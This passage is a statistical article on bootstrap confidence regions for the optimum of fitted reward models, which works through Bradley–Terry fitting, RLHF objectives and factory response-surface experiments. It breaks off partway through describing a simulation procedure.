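# Bootstrap confidence regions for the optimum of a fitted reward model

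## Reward models, fitted optima and the bootstrap

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers fit it to preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better than the other, and then look for whatever scores highest. This fitted optimum may be the value of an adjustable setting or the behaviour of an entire language model. It depends on the comparisons used in the fit, and a new set would give a different optimum. Statisticians who tune industrial processes face the same problem when they fit a curve to a few experimental runs and find its peak. They have long drawn confidence regions around such peaks to show which other settings are also consistent with the data. Some of these regions are calculated from formulas, and others with the bootstrap, a method that recomputes the optimum on many data sets drawn from the original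 one.

Work on reward models mostly skips this step. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates on reward models, criticizes the standard approach for keeping a single score per output and neglecting the uncertainty left by a finite set of comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

The most common kind of reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, then writes each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number. The formula becomes

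P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

Suppose 40 people compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 30 of them prefer A. The likelihood is highest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 30/40, so the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A language model can produce far too many responses to fit a separate score for each, so developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. If they fit only that layer, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the network computes for a response, and the fitting reduces to a logistic regression on differences between feature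 vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

The data determine only those differences. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the 40 votes exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for every prompt wouldn't change the fit either. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and two reward models can agree on every comparison even if all their scores differ. The location of the optimum is still meaningful, because adding a constant doesn't move a peak.

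Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also assume that every alternative wins at least one comparison against every other. This rules out cases with no finite answer. If all 40 people had chosen A, for example, a larger gap would always fit better than a smaller one.

### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model against it. In this setting they call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The full procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is

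maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π produces, and π₀ is a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses π produces. It is zero when the two policies match and large when π often produces responses that are improbable under π₀. The weight β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given KL divergence.

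Liu and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective, in which the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference policy produces the two responses from before equally often, then with a gap of ln 3 and β = 1, the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it is 59,049 to 1. So a small β turns a modest difference in scores into near-certainty, and it magnifies any error in that difference too. In practice, training only approximates this solution, because no one can list all the responses.

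According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty of this sort. The reinforcement learning runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) don't, but they are a different kind of training, in which the reward doesn't come from a model of human preferences.

### Where learned rewards are in use

That other branch has grown quickly. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For open-ended work, they can have a language model grade the response against a written rubric. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* calls reinforcement learning on such rewards a standard stage of training. Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to RLHF because they think checkable rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

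*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA combined training from checkers and reward models for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model, sending each sample to one or the other. NVIDIA also trained a chat specialist, mainly by RLHF and using some newly collected preference data, then distilled it into the final model alongside specialists in reasoning, software and vision. The chat specialist supplied the training signal for 20% of prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers their use in choosing among answers after training and in filtering synthetic training data.

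NVIDIA's reward model is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement as text, rather than a plain Bradley–Terry model. For an earlier model in the family, the company trained such a model partly on human votes from a public chatbot arena. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies which found that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. The formulas above don't describe them exactly, but they also learn from a finite set of human judgements, so we can still ask how far the optimum would move with a different set. Answering that takes more compute, since each repetition means training a large model again.

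### What "the best setting" can mean

Sometimes developers need to optimise only one, two or three numerical settings. These might include the sampling temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its next word, the penalty weight β, or the share each term gets when several rewards are added together. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names this last choice, what to reward and how much, as one of the central difficulties of reinforcement learning. Even a single reward rule can require developers to pick several specific numbers. When NVIDIA trained a video specialist for Nemotron, it gave a correct answer its full reward if the reasoning took no more than 1,024 tokens (word pieces). For longer reasoning, it gradually reduced the reward multiplier to 0.95 at 4,096 tokens and held it there.

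Tunable settings are few and mostly continuous, so a confidence region for their best values is an interval or an area in a plane. The best value may also lie at or beyond the edge of the range tested. When NVIDIA trained a smaller model on mixtures with 10%, 20% and 30% of text in Indian languages, the average over four benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 64.6 to 65.6. The engineers declined to call 30% optimal for the bigger model. Because the best share was also the largest one tested, the experiment did not locate a peak, and resampling its results cannot locate one.

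When the optimum is chosen from a list, it can't shift slightly, because nothing lies between two items. It either stays the same or jumps to another item. Best-of-N sampling is one such choice: the policy writes N responses, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Developers also choose among saved versions of a model (NVIDIA chose the version of its reasoning specialist saved after 80 updates), and users choose among models on a leaderboard. In these cases, a confidence region is the set of items that could still be the best.

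The optimum can also be a whole policy, which gives a probability for every response to every prompt. One could in principle define a region in the space of policies, but nobody could plot it or check a new policy against it by eye. It's more practical to work with a number computed from the policy, such as its average score or how often it gives response A.

### Resampling the data

Ideally, we would measure how much a result varies by chance by drawing many samples from the population, computing the result on each and looking at the spread. Usually there is only one sample, so the bootstrap draws samples from an estimate of the population instead. The simplest estimate is the original sample. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) illustrates this with a student who timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television. The times, in minutes, were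 6.95, 7.62, 8.233, 8.516, 8.583, 10.013, 10.15, 10.35, 10.62 and 11.016, and their mean was 9.21.

A resample is ten values drawn from this list with replacement, so some values can appear twice and others not at all. A resample with 6.95 and 10.62 twice each, and without 8.516 and 10.013, has a mean of 9.11. Hesterberg repeated the draw 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting means, called the bootstrap standard error, was 0.416 minutes. The middle 95% of the means ran from 8.38 to 9.99, a range called the bootstrap percentile interval.

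The same method works on the 40 votes, with each resample made of 40 draws from the original votes. In the middle 95% of resamples, A wins between 24 and 35 votes, which corresponds to a score gap between A and B of about 0.4 to 1.9. With β = 0.5, A's share under the optimal policy then ranges from 69% to 98%, around a fitted value of 90%. For a knob, one resamples the comparisons, refits the reward model and records where the new peak is. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a cloud of peak locations.

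Hesterberg emphasises that the cloud centres on the result from the original sample, not on the truth. The bootstrap therefore measures how precise an estimate is but does not improve it. If the student's ten half-hours were unusually heavy on commercials, every resample is still drawn from those same half-hours, and increasing the number of resamples from a thousand to a million only smooths the histogram.

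He also advises drawing resamples in the way the original data arose. This matters a good deal for preference data, because votes from the same person are probably not independent. If eight people cast five votes each, one should resample the people, not the 40 votes. Very small samples can also make the fitted gap infinite. If five votes split four to one for A, about a third of resamples contain no vote for B (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and the fitted gap in those resamples is infinite.

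### Nominal level and coverage

A confidence region is a set computed from data by a fixed procedure meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions. That share, often 95%, is the nominal level. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the region actually contains the true value. Both numbers describe the procedure rather than any single region, which either contains the true value or doesn't. The true value is rarely known with real data, so statisticians mostly measure coverage in simulations where they set it themselves.

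Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in samples as small as the student's. One reason is that a sample is slightly less spread out than the population it came from, which shrinks the bootstrap standard error of a mean by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). With ten observations the difference is small: the bootstrap gives 0.416 and the usual formula gives 0.441. But when one resamples within groups, n is the size of each group. Hesterberg once taught a course for a British government department whose survey had two people in each group, and there the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), or about 30%. The same underestimate affects anyone who collects two votes per prompt and resamples within prompts.

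Separate 95% intervals for two settings generally don't combine into a 95% region for the pair. Suppose the interval for temperature runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and the interval for β from 0.02 to 0.05. The rectangle they form misses the true pair whenever either interval misses its true value. If the misses are independent, the rectangle contains the true pair in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of repetitions. In the worst case, where the two intervals never miss together, it does so in 90%. With five settings and independent misses, coverage drops to 77%.

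Widening each interval to 97.5% fixes this, because two such intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage for the pair, whatever the dependence between them. For a normally distributed estimate, each interval then extends 2.24 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The resulting box may include corners that are inconsistent with the data. If resamples with a high best temperature nearly always have a high best β, the cloud of peaks is a narrow diagonal band and most of the box is empty. An ellipse can follow the band if the cloud is roughly elliptical.

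### Three questions about one optimum

People who ask how certain an optimum is may have any of three questions in mind.

Users of a reward model may want to know where the fitted optimum would land if they collected the same kind of data again, with similar prompts, the same pool of judges and the same number of votes. This question of repeatability is the one the bootstrap imitates most directly. But the cloud of bootstrap optima shows how far a single fitted optimum varies around its long-run centre, and both the present result and the next one vary. For two batches of equal size, the typical distance between the two results is therefore √2 times what the cloud suggests, or about 40% larger.

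A confidence region is normally meant to cover the point where the reward model's optimum would settle with unlimited data of the same kind. The bootstrap relies on the assumption that resampled optima should scatter around the fitted optimum much as fitted optima scatter around the unlimited-data one. When this assumption holds, coverage is near the nominal level. It can fail when samples are small, when the result depends on a few observations, or when the fit has a systematic bias that the resamples don't reproduce.

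Most people, though, care about the optimum of what people want. The fitted score is a proxy reward, which developers optimise because they can't optimise what people want directly, and its peak may be in the wrong place even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study one way this can happen. In their model, each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for each alternative and votes by their own Bradley–Terry rule, with log-odds equal to the difference in utilities times a constant s. The developer then fits a single reward to everybody's votes.

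Suppose, in their framework, that 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.8, the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, and s is 10. B is the better choice, with an average value of 0.88 against 0.60 for A. But the majority picks A with probability σ(0.2s) = σ(2), or 88%, and the minority almost never does, so A gets 52.8% of the votes and the higher fitted score. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point. Almost every resample would therefore rank A first, and a bootstrap region would contain only A, excluding the better choice.

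Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can be much worse. They measure it as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves. For RLHF, this ratio can reach roughly s without a KL limit. With the limit, it can grow exponentially in s, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no bound in terms of s. These are worst cases over all possible populations and give little information about the typical size of the problem. However, when each user casts only one vote, every training method falls short of the best average utility by a factor of about s/2 on some population, for any s.

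Resampling can address at most the first two questions. It redraws votes that people cast, under the model that the developer chose, so it adds no information about how strongly the minority felt or how people would judge outputs that nobody compared. The lack of judgements on those outputs is serious once training pushes a policy towards them, a problem known as overoptimisation.

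## A two-factor factory experiment: the rectangular and the elliptical region

A company that makes microfibre tows, which are bundles of very fine filaments, wanted its fibres to be 50 microns thick. The thickness depends mainly on two settings, the polymer's temperature and feed speed. Park (2012), in *Determination of the Joint Confidence Region of Optimal Operating Conditions*, used the company's measurements to draw two confidence regions around the best pair of settings, one rectangular and one elliptical. Park (2013) is a journal version of this work.

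Engineers call the problem of hitting a target while keeping the variation around it small robust design. Park complains that most of the robust design literature gives a single best setting without assessing its accuracy, which is also the usual practice with reward models. The factory's data are measured diameters instead of votes, and they are unusually clean, so it's easier to see what each construction does.

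### Ninety fibres and two surfaces

The company tried three temperatures with three feed speeds and measured ten fibres at each of the nine combinations. Park codes each setting from −1 (the lowest value tried) to 1 (the highest). These are the average diameters in microns, with the sample variances in brackets:

| | Low temperature (−1) | Middle (0) | High (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feed (1) | 92.8 (11.6) | 79.0 (2.4) | 107.9 (4.5) |
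| Middle (0) | 63.9 (3.9) | 51.9 (1.8) | 80.0 (6.2) |
| Slow feed (−1) | 75.9 (4.3) | 64.2 (6.9) | 91.2 (6.4) |

Park then fits two response surfaces, which are functions that relate the settings to an outcome. With x₁ for temperature and x₂ for feed speed, the mean diameter M and the variance V are

M(x) = 51.741 + 7.750x₁ + 8.053x₂ + 20.262x₁² + 19.939x₂² − 0.038x₁x₂

log V(x) = 0.841 − 0.015x₁ − 0.068x₂ + 0.620x₁² + 0.421x₂² − 0.339x₁x₂.

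Fitting the logarithm ensures that the predicted variance is never negative. The best setting is the one that minimises the squared loss

(M(x) − 50)² + V(x), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

This is the average squared distance of a fibre from the 50-micron target. Its minimum is at (−0.168, −0.179), slightly cooler and slower than the middle of the range.

The mean surface is bowl-shaped. Its lowest point, calculated from the coefficients above, is at (−0.191, −0.202), where the predicted diameter is 50.19 microns, so no setting has a predicted mean of exactly 50. An older method, proposed by Vining and Myers in 1990, minimises the variance among settings whose predicted mean equals the target, so it would have no solution here. The squared loss allows a small deviation from the target, and its minimum is a little way up the side of the bowl, where the variance is slightly lower.

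The data support the mean surface much better than the variance surface. If we pool the nine variances, each average has a standard error of 0.73 microns, while neighbouring averages differ by more than 11 microns. The fitted bowl also passes within 0.75 microns of all nine averages, so the quadratic shape is adequate at the points tested. If the true variance were the same everywhere and diameters were normally distributed, the logarithms of nine variances from ten fibres each would have a standard deviation of about 0.50 by chance. The observed standard deviation is 0.57, so the variance surface may be mostly noise, but it still affects the location of the fitted optimum.

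### Resampling within each setting

With a single response surface, one can calculate a confidence region for the optimum from the variances and covariances of the coefficients. Park considers this quite difficult with two surfaces, particularly in small samples, and turns to the bootstrap:

1. At each of the nine combinations, draw ten diameters with replacement from the ten measured there.
2. Compute the nine new averages and variances, and refit both surfaces.
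3. Minimise the squared loss again and record the best pair of settings.
4. Repeat until there are 999 resampled optima.

Drawing within each combination keeps the nine settings fixed, as they were in the experiment, and preserves the differences in variance that the second surface is meant to describe. A common alternative is to pool the residuals (the gaps between measured and fitted values) and add randomly drawn ones back to the fitted surface. A building-design study, *Response Surface Methodology coupled with desirability functions for multi-objective optimization* (2024), did this 1,000 times and computed a separate 95% interval for each factor of the optimum. In the fibre experiment, pooling would give every combination the same residual variance and flatten the variance surface. According to *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016), residual resampling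 is inconsistent for simultaneous inference when variances differ, so its errors do not disappear with more data.

Resampling within groups of ten makes the spread of each average about 5% too small, because of the √((n − 1)/n) factor from the previous section. It also lowers the variances of the resampled groups. When Hesterberg resampled the ten television times, the variance averaged 1.76, compared with 1.95 in the original sample. In Park's procedure, the same shrinkage lowers all nine log variances by similar amounts, which changes the height of the variance surface more than its shape.

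Park lists seven of the 999 resampled optima. They show a pattern when sorted by the mean diameter that each resample's surface predicts at its optimum. The last column gives each optimum's distance from (−0.191, −0.202), the lowest point of the original surface.

| Temperature | Feed speed | Predicted mean (microns) | Distance from lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.268 | −0.141 | 50.024 | 0.10 |
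| −0.079 | −0.146 | 50.036 | 0.13 |
| −0.254 | −0.089 | 50.060 | 0.13 |
| −0.154 | −0.207 | 50.255 | 0.04 |
| −0.202 | −0.197 | 50.399 | 0.01 |
| −0.169 | −0.196 | 50.503 | 0.02 |
| −0.207 | −0.207 | 50.692 | 0.02 |

Where the predicted mean is well above 50, the optimum stays close to the bottom of the bowl, because the whole bowl lies above 50 and its lowest point is the closest the process can get to the target. Where the predicted mean is almost exactly 50, the optimum lands further away and in no consistent direction. In these resamples the bowl dips below 50, so a whole ring of settings hits the target, and the noisy variance surface determines which part of the ring has the lowest loss. A dip of half a micron gives a ring with a radius of about 0.16. The height of the lowest point has a standard error of roughly half a micron, so the bowl should dip below the target in about a third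 of resamples.

The optima thus form a dense cluster surrounded by scattered points, and a single standard deviation describes neither part well. The distances between the optima matter less to the factory than their size suggests. On the original surfaces, the worst of the seven settings in the table has a loss about 10% higher than the fitted optimum, while the loss at the centre of the design is more than twice as high. A confidence region for the location of an optimum doesn't show how much the loss would increase at other points in the region.

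### The rectangle

The rectangular region combines an interval for the best temperature, C₁, with an interval for the best feed speed, C₂. It misses the true pair θ = (θ₁, θ₂) if either interval misses. Adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both miss twice, so the sum can only be too large:

P(θ outside the rectangle) ≤ P(θ₁ outside C₁) + P(θ₂ outside C₂) = α₁ + α₂.

This is the Bonferroni argument. Park wants a 90% region and allows each interval a 5% chance of missing. With d settings and a total allowance of α, each interval is allowed an α/d chance of missing. The argument requires each interval to have 95% coverage, which the bootstrap doesn't guarantee.

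To find the interval for temperature, Park sorts the 999 resampled values from lowest to highest. The 25th and 975th mark the 2.5% and 97.5% points, since 25/1,000 = 0.025. The percentile interval from the previous section would run from one to the other. Park uses them differently. If t is the original estimate and t*₍₂₅₎ and t*₍₉₇₅₎ are the two sorted values, the interval runs

from 2t − t*₍₉₇₅₎ to 2t − t*₍₂₅₎.

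The reasoning is that the estimate should differ from the true optimum in the way the resampled optima differ from the estimate. If some resampled optima are 0.13 above the estimate, then the estimate could be 0.13 above the true optimum. So when the resampled optima have a long tail above the estimate, the region extends far below it.

If the two sorted temperatures were −0.26 and −0.04 and the estimate were −0.168, the percentile interval would be −0.26 to −0.04. Park's formula would give −0.296 to −0.076, which has the same length but sits 0.036 lower. Park reports this shift in the real data, where the rectangle sits below and to the left of the main cloud, and attributes it to bias and skewness in the resampled optima. The biases are only 0.002 for temperature and 0.004 for feed speed, and a bias moves Park's reflected interval by only twice its size relative to the percentile interval,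 so most of the shift must come from skewness.

Hesterberg calls this construction the reverse percentile interval and advises against using it. It works well when the estimate has a simple bias, which the reflection corrects, but with skewed data it extends the interval further on the wrong side. His example is 23 telephone repair times with a long upper tail and a mean of 16.5. The percentile interval was 10.1 to 25.4, and the reflected one was 7.6 to 22.9. A sample that misses the long tail has too low a mean and too small a standard error, so a correct interval has to reach further up. For one skewed distribution, Hesterberg calculates that a correct 90% interval should extend 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above, while the reflected interval extends 1.81 below and 1.43 above.

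These figures don't transfer directly to the fibres, because an optimum isn't a mean. But the reflection relies on errors behaving the same way whatever the truth is, and in this experiment they don't. If the true bowl had its minimum at 51 microns, the fitted optima would cluster near its lowest point, whereas with a minimum of 49.5 they would scatter around a ring. The percentile interval is no better justified here, but it would at least cover the cloud of resampled optima.

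### The ellipse

Park's second region treats the two settings together. It measures how far a candidate pair θ is from the estimated optimum T with

Q(θ) = (T − θ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (T − θ).

Σ̂ is a two-by-two matrix of the estimated variances and covariance of the best temperature and best feed speed. With one setting, Q would be the squared distance from T, measured in standard errors. With two, it also depends on how the errors in the two estimates are correlated. The pairs with Q below some cut-off form an ellipse centred on T.

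If T were normally distributed and Σ̂ exactly right, Q at the true optimum would follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It would be below 4.61 in 90% of repetitions, and 4.61 would be the cut-off for a 90% region. Park considers such cut-offs often unreliable and estimates one by resampling. For each resampled optimum T*, with the original estimate t in the place of the truth, Park computes

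Q* = (T* − t)ᵀ Σ̂*⁻¹ (T* − t),

and uses the 900th of the 999 sorted values instead of 4.61.

The matrix Σ̂* has to be computed from the resample itself, because in a new experiment the matrix would change along with the optimum. This requires a bootstrap inside the bootstrap. Park treats each resample as if it were the original data, draws 100 further resamples from it, finds their optima and computes the variances and covariance of those optima. This takes 999 + 999 × 100 = 100,899 refits, each with two regressions and a search for the minimum. The refits take little computation for surfaces with six coefficients each, but a reward model would have to be trained 100,899 times, and the computation is only one of the difficulties that come with thousands of dimensions.

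The inner bootstrap is important in this experiment because the precision of the optimum varies so much between resamples. If a resample's bowl has a minimum of 50.7, its second-level optima will mostly be close together, but if the minimum is below 50, they will be scattered. Using the same fixed matrix for every resample would ignore this difference.

The bootstrap t interval also divides by a freshly estimated spread. Hesterberg compared seven intervals for the means of normal and exponential populations, and the bootstrap t had the best overall coverage. He says the method suits averages and medians but performs poorly for correlation coefficients. It isn't obvious whether a fitted optimum is more like an average or median, or more like a correlation coefficient.

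Hesterberg also recommends more resamples, 10,000 for routine work. With 999, the true tail probability at the 25th sorted value can be anywhere between about 1.5% and 3.5%, so two people who run the same analysis on the same fibres could draw noticeably different rectangles. Using 10,000 resamples, with 100 inner resamples each, would take just over a million refits.

### What the ellipse includes and the rectangle leaves out

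Suppose the diameter depended mostly on the sum of the two settings, so that a higher temperature could make up for a slower feed. The data would determine the best sum precisely, but only roughly how to divide it between temperature and feed speed. An experiment that overestimated the best temperature would usually underestimate the best feed speed, and the two errors might have a correlation of −0.9.

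In units of standard errors, the 90% Bonferroni rectangle then extends 1.96 in each direction from the estimate. The pair 1.8 above the estimate for temperature and 1.8 below it for feed speed has a Q of 3.4, which is under the ellipse's cutoff of 4.61, so it is inside both regions. The pair 1.8 above the estimate on both settings is also in the rectangle, but its Q is 65. The rectangle therefore includes a possible optimum that the data rule out almost completely.

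The rectangle can also leave out plausible pairs. A pair 2.1 above on temperature and 1.9 below on feed speed has a Q of 4.4, so it is inside the ellipse, but it is outside the rectangle because 2.1 exceeds 1.96. The ellipse has about 41% of the rectangle's area. If the estimates were uncorrelated, it would have 94%, and its size would be little reason to prefer it.

The sup-t method can also produce a smaller rectangle. It finds the smallest common multiplier that gives the rectangle its intended joint coverage, given the estimated correlations. Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*. *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics* (2026) shows that such a multiplier always lies between the value for a single interval and the Bonferroni value. For a 90% region with two settings,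 these values are 1.645 and 1.96.

How much smaller the sup-t box is than the Bonferroni box depends on the correlation between the estimates. Zivich and colleagues estimated how a two-drug HIV treatment changed two kinds of immune cell count compared with one drug. The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.23, and the 95% multiplier fell only from 2.24 with Bonferroni to 2.23 with sup-t. In a regression with four coefficients, the Bonferroni box had 1.4 times the volume of the sup-t box. Zivich and colleagues accept that ellipses are smaller but find them harder to report. A factory manager can put two intervals on a sheet of paper next to the machine, but an ellipse needs a plot, and a region for four settings is difficult to plot.

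The ellipse is symmetric about the estimate, and resampling the cut-off changes its size but not its shape. In Park's data, it therefore avoids the rectangle's shift down and to the left, but it cannot follow a skewed cloud or separate the knot from the halo.

Trotta, Cacace and Semeraro (2022), in *Process optimization via confidence region*, do not fix the region's shape in advance. They made 104 small plastic parts under varying settings of five controls, and looked for the settings that gave heavy parts without flash, the excess plastic that squeezes out between the halves of a mould. They bootstrapped the fitted models for weight and flash, discarded the most extreme sets of coefficients and found the optimum for each remaining set. Their region is the convex hull of those optima, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, so it can extend further to one side if the optima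 do.

Park applies the rectangle and the ellipse to this one data set and does not measure the coverage of either, so 90% is only their nominal level.

### The diameter at the optimum

Park also gives a 90% interval of 49.36 to 50.59 microns for the mean diameter at the optimum, around an estimate of 50.30. (The printed coefficients give 50.21.) Park notes that the interval is shifted to the left and attributes this to a bootstrap bias of 0.17.

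The shift suggests that Park used the same reflection as for the rectangle. If so, the middle 90% of the resampled means ran from 2 × 50.30 − 50.59 = 50.01 to 2 × 50.30 − 49.36 = 51.24. Reflection would then explain why about half of the published interval is below 50, even though at most one resampled mean in twenty was. Under this loss function, the mean at the optimum is seldom much below 50 microns, because when a fitted bowl dips below the target, the best setting is usually on its side, where the mean is about 50.

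The bootstrap finds a new optimum in each resample and computes the mean there. A factory that has already set its machine to (−0.168, −0.179) may instead want an interval for the true mean at that fixed setting. The ordinary regression formula, with the nine variances pooled, gives a 90% interval of roughly 49.3 to 51.1 microns. Similarly, if a developer has already chosen a sampling temperature for a language model, the score at that temperature and the score at the best temperature need separate intervals.

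### What preference data often lack

Park's procedure depends on having ten measurements at every setting, but collections of preference comparisons often have only one judgement per pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, needed pairs that several people had judged. Most pairs in a well-known set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts had a single judge, and keeping only those with at least two left 3,217. MultiPref, a data set of comparisons between chatbot responses, has four judgements per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for its training data "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

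With one vote per pair, resampling within pairs returns the same vote every time, so all the refitted models are identical and the region shrinks to a point. Four votes per pair prevent this collapse, but the small-group underestimate remains, at about 13%. The usual remedy is to resample whole comparisons or people, but this simulates a different experiment, in which the set of pairs would also change from one repetition to the next.

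Repeated measurements also make it possible to check the model. The ten fibres at each setting give an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the fitted bowl, and the bowl differs from the nine averages by no more than this noise would explain. The bootstrap cannot replace that check. When Hesterberg fits a straight line to visibly curved data, the resampled lines centre on the original line, with no sign that it is wrong. With a single vote per pair, it's much harder to tell a badly shaped reward model from ordinary disagreement.

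Asking the same person twice doesn't always produce the same answer either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Of the 1,047 judgements, 75 were repeats by ten participants who saw the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68%). Agreement was 74% when the first judgement had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people who had scored pairs of very similar prompts and responses. In one data set, the typical annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of those pairs.

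Like several votes from one person, the ten fibres at a setting may not be fully independent. If they all came from one production run, the resamples would not reflect any variation between runs, and both of Park's regions would be too small.

A diameter measurement also provides more information than a vote. Measuring ten fibres gives their average diameter to within 0.73 microns, on a surface that rises by more than 50 microns. With ten votes on two evenly matched responses, the vote share has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a tie from a clear preference.

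Finally, the experiment had only two settings, each with a fixed range, and nine points spread evenly across those ranges. The fitted optimum is well inside them, with measurements on every side. Even in ordinary factory experiments, the optimum can fall at the edge of the allowed range. For Trotta and colleagues, the best melt temperature was the highest allowed, and the best mould temperature and injection speed were the lowest. If nearly every resample puts the best value of a setting at the same limit, the confidence region becomes flat in that direction, and the flatness reflects only the limit the engineers chose. A language model trained against a reward model usually has no such fixed limits.

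## Simulated surfaces with a known peak: how often the region contains it

Statisticians can check how often a region contains the true peak by using a simulated surface whose peak they know. They can't check Park's regions for the microfibre factory this way, because nobody knows the factory's true best settings. In a simulation, they add random noise to the surface's values at the settings of an imaginary experiment, compute a region from the noisy results and check whether the peak is inside. If they repeat this 500 times and about 90% of the regions contain the peak, that percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small shortfalls in coverage can go unnoticed.

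### Box and Hunter's region for a level point

The oldest construction, which Box and Hunter published in 1954, needs no resampling. It applies to quadratic surfaces

f(x) = β₀ + xᵀβ + xᵀBx,

where x lists k settings, β holds the linear coefficients, and the symmetric matrix B holds the curvatures and interactions. At a peak inside the range, the slope is zero in every direction. Box and Hunter therefore take each candidate x in turn and test whether the true slope there could be zero. The region contains every x that passes:

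d(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ d(x) ≤ k · F.

Here d(x) is the fitted slope and V is its estimated covariance matrix. For a 95% region, F is the 95% point of the F distribution with k and n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs and p is the number of coefficients. The fitted slope is a linear function of the coefficients, so the test is exact if the noise is normal.

However, the region covers the stationary point, where the surface is level. This point can be a peak, the bottom of a basin or a saddle, where the surface rises in one direction and falls in another. The eigenvalues of B are proportional to the curvatures along the surface's principal axes. They are all negative at a peak and have mixed signs at a saddle, but Box and Hunter's test doesn't check their signs.

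In a polymer experiment, chemists varied the concentrations of two constituents and the temperature over 16 runs, looking for the most elastic product. The fitted quadratic explains 97.2% of the variation in elasticity (R² = 0.972), and its peak at (0.46, −0.46, 0.15) is well inside the range of −2 to 2. The Box–Hunter region still splits in two, as del Castillo, Chen and colleagues report in *Confidence Regions for the Location of Response Surface Optima*, because the data leave a real chance that the surface is a saddle, whose level point would be far from the fitted peak.

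The eigenvalues, calculated from the published coefficients, are −10.0, −4.4 and −1.8, the last for the flattest axis. If the surface along that axis is bz + λz², it is level at z = −b/(2λ). With b = 1, the level point is at 1 when λ is −0.5, at 5 when λ is −0.1, and at −5 when λ is +0.1. As λ passes through zero, the level point goes to infinity in one direction and returns from the other, so if the data allow both signs of λ, the confidence region has two pieces with a gap between them. This can happen even with a high R², because the steeper axes can account for most of the variation.

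Sambucini's *Confidence regions for the stationary point of a quadratic response surface* gives a two-factor chemical example with an R² of 0.979. The 95% Box–Hunter region again splits into two unbounded parts, even though the separate 95% intervals for the two eigenvalues exclude zero. Sambucini instead proposes a normal-approximation region, which is always a bounded ellipse around the fitted stationary point, with a covariance matrix from a large-sample formula.

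Sambucini then simulated 1,000 experiments of 12 runs for each of nine combinations of surface shape and peak location. At a nominal level of 95%, the Box–Hunter region contained the peak in 95.1% to 95.6% of experiments, and the ellipse in 92.7% to 97.0%. The ellipse did worst when the surface was nearly flat in one direction and the peak was on the edge of the experimental range. A region with the correct coverage can still be too large to help choose a setting. For one rounder surface, both methods had a coverage of about 95%, but 58% of the ellipses that contained the peak fitted inside the experimental range, compared with 22% of the Box–Hunter regions that contained it.

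### Five hundred experiments of thirteen runs

Gibb, Lu and Carter (2007), in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology*, change the target. They look for the setting with the highest response within the experimental range, which means the same thing whether the surface is a hill, a basin or a saddle. It only has to be unique, so exact ties cause trouble. Their procedure is:

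1. Fit the quadratic surface by least squares and compute the residuals.
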